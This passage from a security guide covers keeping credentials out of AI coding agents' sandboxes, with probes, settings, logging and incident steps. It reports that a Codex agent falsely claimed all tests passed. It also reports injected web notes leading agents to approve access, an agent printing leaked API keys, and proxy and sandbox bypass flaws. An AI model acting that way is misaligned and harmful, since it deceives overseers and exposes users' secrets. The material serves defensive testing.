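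These rules are more reliable when a program enforces them than when the agent is only told to follow them. In all 73 undefended runs in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a two-sentence note on a web page got browser agents to approve access that their task had never mentioned. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. When the service compared each request with the task, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agent sent the request every time, and all legitimate requests went through. However, the tasks named the permitted action exactly, and a real request such as "sort out the repository" would give the service much less to compare.

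SSH keys present the same choice. Docker Sandboxes forwards the user's SSH agent into the sandbox when one is running, and the sandbox's network rules limit which servers the code can log in to. Instead of forwarding the agent, CapSeal's broker runs the command itself, on a named server whose identity it has checked, and only if the command fits an approved template. Programs that need a normal SSH agent won't work with CapSeal, but the code can't log in to any other server.

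### The broker as a target

A broker holds many keys in one program that hostile code is allowed to contact, so Jin and colleagues call it a "high-value target". Ghosh tested Tracekit Box's parsers by fuzzing, which means feeding them large amounts of malformed input, and found nine flaws, six of them in the network proxy. In the most serious, an unusual form of web address inside an approved connection got past the proxy's check of the destination. The proxy inserted the real key, and a server that routed requests by that address could have passed the key to another site. Ghosh has fixed all nine flaws, but nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent that is trying to escape the sandbox.

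A builder can reduce the risk in several ways:

- **Run the broker under its own account**, with no socket or file that the sandbox can reach except the one for requests.
- **Give each broker few keys**, ideally only those for one session, so that a flaw exposes little.
- **Refuse unusual requests.** The broker should build the outgoing request from the host and path it has checked, instead of forwarding the original text.
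- **Don't follow redirects in the broker.** A redirect to another host should go back to the code, which then sends a new request that the broker checks from the beginning.
- **Log each use of a key**, with the credential's name, the host and the decision.

If the broker runs on the same host as the sandboxes, an attacker who takes over that host may be able to copy the keys. Vercel's firewall shares a host with its sandboxes, and PwnEscape let code in Vercel's virtual machines read that host's kernel memory. A service that runs strangers' code can put the broker on a separate machine and keep only a session token on the sandboxes' host. An attacker who takes over the host can then misuse the keys until the operator revokes the token, but cannot copy them.

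## Testing the boundary and watching it in use

The code may not be limited in the way its settings were meant to limit it. A builder can test this by planting fake credentials, running a harmless program through the code tool and recording which values the program can read.

### Planting the fake credentials

The test should run on a system the builder owns, under a spare account with no real credentials, because the commands below overwrite `~/.aws/credentials`. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of agents that save malicious code for later use, describes a similar setup, with fake SSH, AWS and Docker credentials in a temporary home directory and a local server that logged every request.

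These commands plant four marked values for an account named `tester`:

```sh
mkdir -p ~/.aws ~/demo && cd ~/demo
tag=$(python3 -c 'import secrets; print(secrets.token_hex(8))')
export DEMO_API_KEY="canary-key-$tag" PAYROLL_LOGIN="canary-login-$tag"
printf '[default]\naws_secret_access_key = canary-file-%s\n' "$tag" > ~/.aws/credentials
echo "DB_PASSWORD=canary-mount-$tag" > .env
```

The two variables test different weaknesses. A filter that matches secret-sounding names should remove `DEMO_API_KEY` but may let `PAYROLL_LOGIN` through. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends planting one variable for each name pattern that a filter is meant to catch. The random tag lets testers search for copies later.

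The test also needs a web server on a second machine, preferably with a public address. Many sandboxes block local addresses separately, so a request to a server on the same machine could fail even when the sandbox allows other outbound traffic. Running `python3 -m http.server 8000` in an empty directory is enough, and it prints a line for every request.

The builder saves this program as `probe.py` in `~/demo` and replaces `probe.example.net` with the test server's name:

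```python
import os, urllib.request as u

print("env", [name for name, value in os.environ.items() if "canary-" in value])
for label, path in (("file", "/home/tester/.aws/credentials"),
                    ("mount", "/home/tester/demo/.env")):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            print(label, "READ" if "canary-" in f.read() else "no marker")
    except OSError as error:
        print(label, type(error).__name__)
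for label, handlers in (("proxy", []), ("direct", [u.ProxyHandler({})])):
    try:
        url = "http://probe.example.net:8000/?" + label
        print(label, u.build_opener(*handlers).open(url, timeout=5).status)
    except OSError as error:
        print(label, type(error).__name__)
```

It prints variable names and results but never a planted value, and it sends no secret to the server.

### Running the probe

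The builder first runs `python3 probe.py` in the ordinary terminal. The script should list both variables, print `READ` twice and print `200` twice. If it doesn't, the test itself is faulty, and a failed connection from the sandbox wouldn't show that the sandbox had blocked it.

The builder then starts the agent from the same terminal, so the agent inherits the variables, and asks it to run the program. With a custom code tool, the builder can instead pass the program's text to the function that runs the model's code. If the sandbox mounts the project at another path, such as `/work`, the program should try both that path and the original one.

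The results should come from the tool's raw output and the server's log, because the model's summary may be wrong. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents with hidden tests and with logs the agents couldn't change. In 11 of 36 steps under a file of project rules, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Its report was accurate for the tests that Codex itself had added.

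| Probe | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| `env` | An empty list | The launcher passes the listed variables, or a login shell or snapshot restores them |
| `file` | An error or `no marker` | The code can read at least some credential files in the home directory |
| `mount` | An error or `no marker` | The shared folder brings its secrets into the sandbox |
| `proxy` | An error, and no request in the server's log | The network rules allow a host that nobody meant to allow |
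| `direct` | An error, and no request in the server's log | Code can ignore the proxy, so domain rules restrain only cooperative programs |
| Ask the agent's built-in file tool to open `~/.aws/credentials` | A refusal | The file rules cover shell commands but not the agent's own tools |
| After the session, run `grep -rl "$tag" ~/.claude ~/.codex` in the ordinary terminal | No file names | A transcript, log or snapshot contains a planted value |

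Reads and connections need to be tested separately. A single test of whether a secret reached the server would pass if either protection worked, so it could hide a failure of the other. For example, if a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox and changes nothing else, its documented defaults should block both connections but let the code read all four values.

Some results will be unclear, such as a timeout while the test server was down. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) records such cases as "inconclusive" rather than as a pass or a fail. The builder should do the same and repeat the probe.

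Once the basic probes pass, the same marked values can test the other paths, such as process records and sockets. Joshi also recommends trying to rename each blocked file and its parent directory from inside the sandbox, because a rule that matches a file path may not protect the file after it moves. Joshi's checklist includes hiding credentials from both commands and built-in file tools, and Joshi's own agent program failed that item.

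### Why a typed command may not test the sandbox

To test Claude Code's sandbox, the user has to ask Claude to run the probe and then decline any request to retry it outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that typing the probe at the `!` prompt usually doesn't test the sandbox, because Claude Code runs most commands typed there with the user's full access. The probe would then read everything, and a working sandbox would appear to have failed.

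Before version 2.1.260, setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false put typed commands in the sandbox in every session. A typed probe could therefore be wrong in the opposite way, passing even if an `excludedCommands` entry let Claude run the same program outside the sandbox.

Custom tools have the same problem. A shell opened in a running container with `docker exec` gets the container's variables but not any that the launcher adds when it starts the model's code. The probe therefore has to go through the real launcher with the tool's usual settings and command-line options. In Claude Code, for instance, starting a session without the project's settings also drops the credential rules in them.

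### Settings that fail open

A control fails open if it allows access when it can't work. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required program such as bubblewrap is missing or the platform is unsupported. These settings prevent that:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

With `failIfUnavailable` set, Claude Code exits if the sandbox is unavailable. Turning off `allowUnsandboxedCommands` prevents Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox, but commands listed in `excludedCommands` still run there. An organisation should put these settings in its managed file. From version 2.1.285, turning off `allowUnsandboxedCommands` in that file also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

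A sandbox can also start with a layer missing. On Linux, the filter that blocks local sockets is optional, and Claude Code starts without it. Another setting, `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`, turns off all the sandbox's file rules, including those for credential files, but leaves the network rules on. Claude Code would still report that the sandbox was enabled, but the `file` probe would print `READ`.

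Other products have failed open in similar ways. CrewAI fell back to restrictions inside Python when Docker was unavailable, and a credential mask can leave a file readable if its pattern matches nothing. The builder can test Claude Code's fallback on Linux by uninstalling bubblewrap on a test machine and starting a new session, which should exit immediately.

### Platform differences and updates

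Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit there. An organisation that sends one configuration with this setting to every computer will stop its Windows users from running Claude Code unless they move to WSL2 or a container. Codex's native Windows sandbox needs its own test.

On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own private `localhost`, so it can't connect directly to services on the host. On a Mac, turning on `network.allowLocalBinding` lets a sandboxed command reach every port on the machine's `localhost`, including those used by databases and debuggers. If that setting is on, the builder should add a probe that connects to a harmless local server.

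A result applies only to the version tested. Soldani (2026) checked the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against version 2.1.241 on 23 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November. In those twelve weeks, Anthropic added 41 pages to its documentation and removed 29. The builder should repeat the test after any change to the settings or update to the agent, sandbox, operating system or container image.

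A service can test each new sandbox automatically before the agent starts. Boundary-Bench, a test system released with *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), does this with a set of probes. Some try a forbidden action directly, some try to get around a rule, and others confirm that permitted actions still work. The last kind catches a sandbox that passes every security test only because nothing in it works. If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox and creates another.

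### Published test suites

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is an early suite of 51 hand-written Python tests for sandboxes. The tests check whether code can gather information about the system, change files, contact outside services or perform dangerous operations such as shutting the machine down. The researchers ran them on one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff ran untrusted code under gVisor on Kubernetes with nearly all network traffic blocked.

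Dyff blocked every outside connection and dangerous operation, whereas all the outside connections succeeded on a research laptop. However, the code on Dyff could read environment variables that contained keys, so the researchers reviewed whether the container needed those variables.

The suite covered one Dyff installation, and some results are indirect because the researchers often checked whether an action was permitted without performing it, to avoid damage. Still, the exposed keys illustrate why a strong boundary needs a separate test for credentials.

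Most newer work doesn't test whether a particular builder's sandbox is sound. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers had almost never compared isolation designs on a shared benchmark. SandboxEscapeBench, one of the reviewed benchmarks, measures whether models can escape from containers with deliberate weaknesses, so it tests the models' capability rather than the soundness of a builder's own sandbox.

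Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 probes for information about the host, such as its processor model and disk serial numbers, on five sandbox products in their default configurations. Two virtual-machine products leaked nothing, a third leaked one item, gVisor leaked two, and a container product leaked ten. Such details can help an attacker identify the host, but they aren't credentials.

In Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues gave 12 models 89 programming tasks each, with and without strict limits on writing, network access and privileges. Under the limits, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks were impossible because they required something the limits forbade. The limits didn't restrict reading, so a planted key could have stayed readable under even the strictest policy.

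Whether a sandbox passes a test suite also depends on who wrote the suite. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes seven versions of a container launcher, each of which passed all its own escape tests. AI agents built the launcher, and separate agents then tried to break it. The first three versions had nine serious flaws, one of which the builders found. The flaws came from what the host shared with the container, and none was an escape from the container's namespaces or privileges. For example, a program on the host followed a link that the code had planted. The final version passed 200 tests, and the reviewers found no further serious flaw.

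Nguyen's reviewers were AI agents too, so the final result is weaker evidence than a human security review. But the early failures show that someone other than the builder should write some of the probes, and that the tests should cover what the host does with the code's files afterwards.

### Logs without secrets

Testing shows how the boundary behaves on one day. Logs can reveal later changes, provided they don't become another store of credentials. The launcher can record which variables it passed without recording their values:

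```python
import json, logging

EXPECTED = {"PATH", "HOME", "LANG"}

def record_launch(session, env):
    extra = sorted(set(env) - EXPECTED)
    level = logging.WARNING if extra else logging.INFO
    logging.log(level, json.dumps({"session": session, "passed": sorted(env),
                                   "unexpected": extra}))
```

The builder calls this just before `subprocess.run`. If a colleague later adds `PAYROLL_LOGIN` to the launcher's list, the log will contain a warning with the variable's name but not the password. Logging hashes of the values instead would be unsafe, because an attacker who gets the log can guess weak passwords and compare the hashes.

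Claude Code can export events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. According to Soldani, these include permission decisions, changes of permission mode and logins, and each event includes an ID for the prompt that led to it. An administrator could set an alert for any session that switches to `bypassPermissions`.

Prempti, an experimental tool that the Falco security project introduced in May 2026, checks each of Claude Code's tool calls before it runs. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, Prempti's default rules cover credential files, the cloud metadata service and attempts to disable the agent's sandbox. In "monitor" mode, Prempti only records matches, so users can adjust the rules before turning on blocking.

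Prempti detects the command that the agent declares, but not what the resulting program does. If the agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records those two commands but none of the files the program opens. Falco's kernel monitoring can detect those file accesses on Linux. Prempti's example rule also writes the full command to the log, including any password typed as an argument. A builder should remove or redact that field.

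### Alerts on planted credentials

After the test, fake credentials can stay in place as alarms. No legitimate program needs them, so opening or using one is suspicious. The simplest alarm is a rule in the outgoing proxy or credential broker that checks requests for the fake value. It catches careless theft but misses encoded values and traffic the proxy can't decrypt.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a stricter design. It plants files with names such as `.env.production.canary` and revokes all the session's tokens as soon as anything reads, changes or even checks the status of one. This can stop an attack quickly, but ordinary tools check file status all the time, so a detailed directory listing would end the session. For a coding agent, it is better to raise an alert when something opens the file and revoke tokens only after something tries to use the fake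 credential.

Marked text can also show where an attack has spread. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the prompt that had worked on Slack, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marked string to the thread to detect whether an agent read the prompt.

### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs and files on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic's business customers evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contains Claude appears to software on the host as a single process, and its isolation prevents that software from inspecting the programs or files inside.

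Anthropic's remedy lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, so a theft could be over before anyone saw the record. The company acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A builder who uses virtual machines can recover some visibility at the boundary. A proxy or broker on the host logs every connection that passes through it, and code in the guest can't alter that log. The guest can also send events out as they happen, so the events recorded before an attacker takes over are preserved. Later events are less reliable because the attacker may control the program that sends them.

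Even a complete log may not reveal misuse. Anthropic notes that if a hostile document causes an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### After a credential is exposed

In Dhuri's study, the program that ran the tests accidentally left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment. In one run, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, listed its environment and printed all four keys. Dhuri had kept the keys out of files, so a test of file access would have missed the problem.

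The container could reach only the model provider and a local test service, but the printed keys still went to the provider with the rest of the output. Dhuri found no runs that had used another vendor's key and no requests to the test service that contained a key. He revoked the keys and removed their values from the published data.

A builder who finds an exposed credential should pause the code tool, so that a new key doesn't leak the same way, and then take these steps:

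1. **Revoke the credential.** Temporary sessions that somebody created with the key may outlive it, so the builder should end those too.
2. **Replace it.** The new credential should have fewer permissions if the work allows. If revoking the old one would stop an important service, the builder can install the replacement first, but shouldn't wait if there are signs of misuse.
3. **Check how it was used.** The provider's logs may show unfamiliar addresses, times or actions between the first possible exposure and the revocation. The builder should also look for new accounts or keys, which an attacker could use after losing the original.
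4. **Repair the path.** The builder fixes the filter, file rule or setting that exposed the credential and removes copies from logs, snapshots and transcripts. A planted value in the same place should then be unreadable before the code tool restarts.

A failed probe can also mean that real credentials were exposed. If the code tool could read `~/.aws/credentials` for six months, the lack of evidence of theft is weak reassurance, because few systems log every file that a program opens. Replacing the keys is usually easier than trying to prove that nobody took them.
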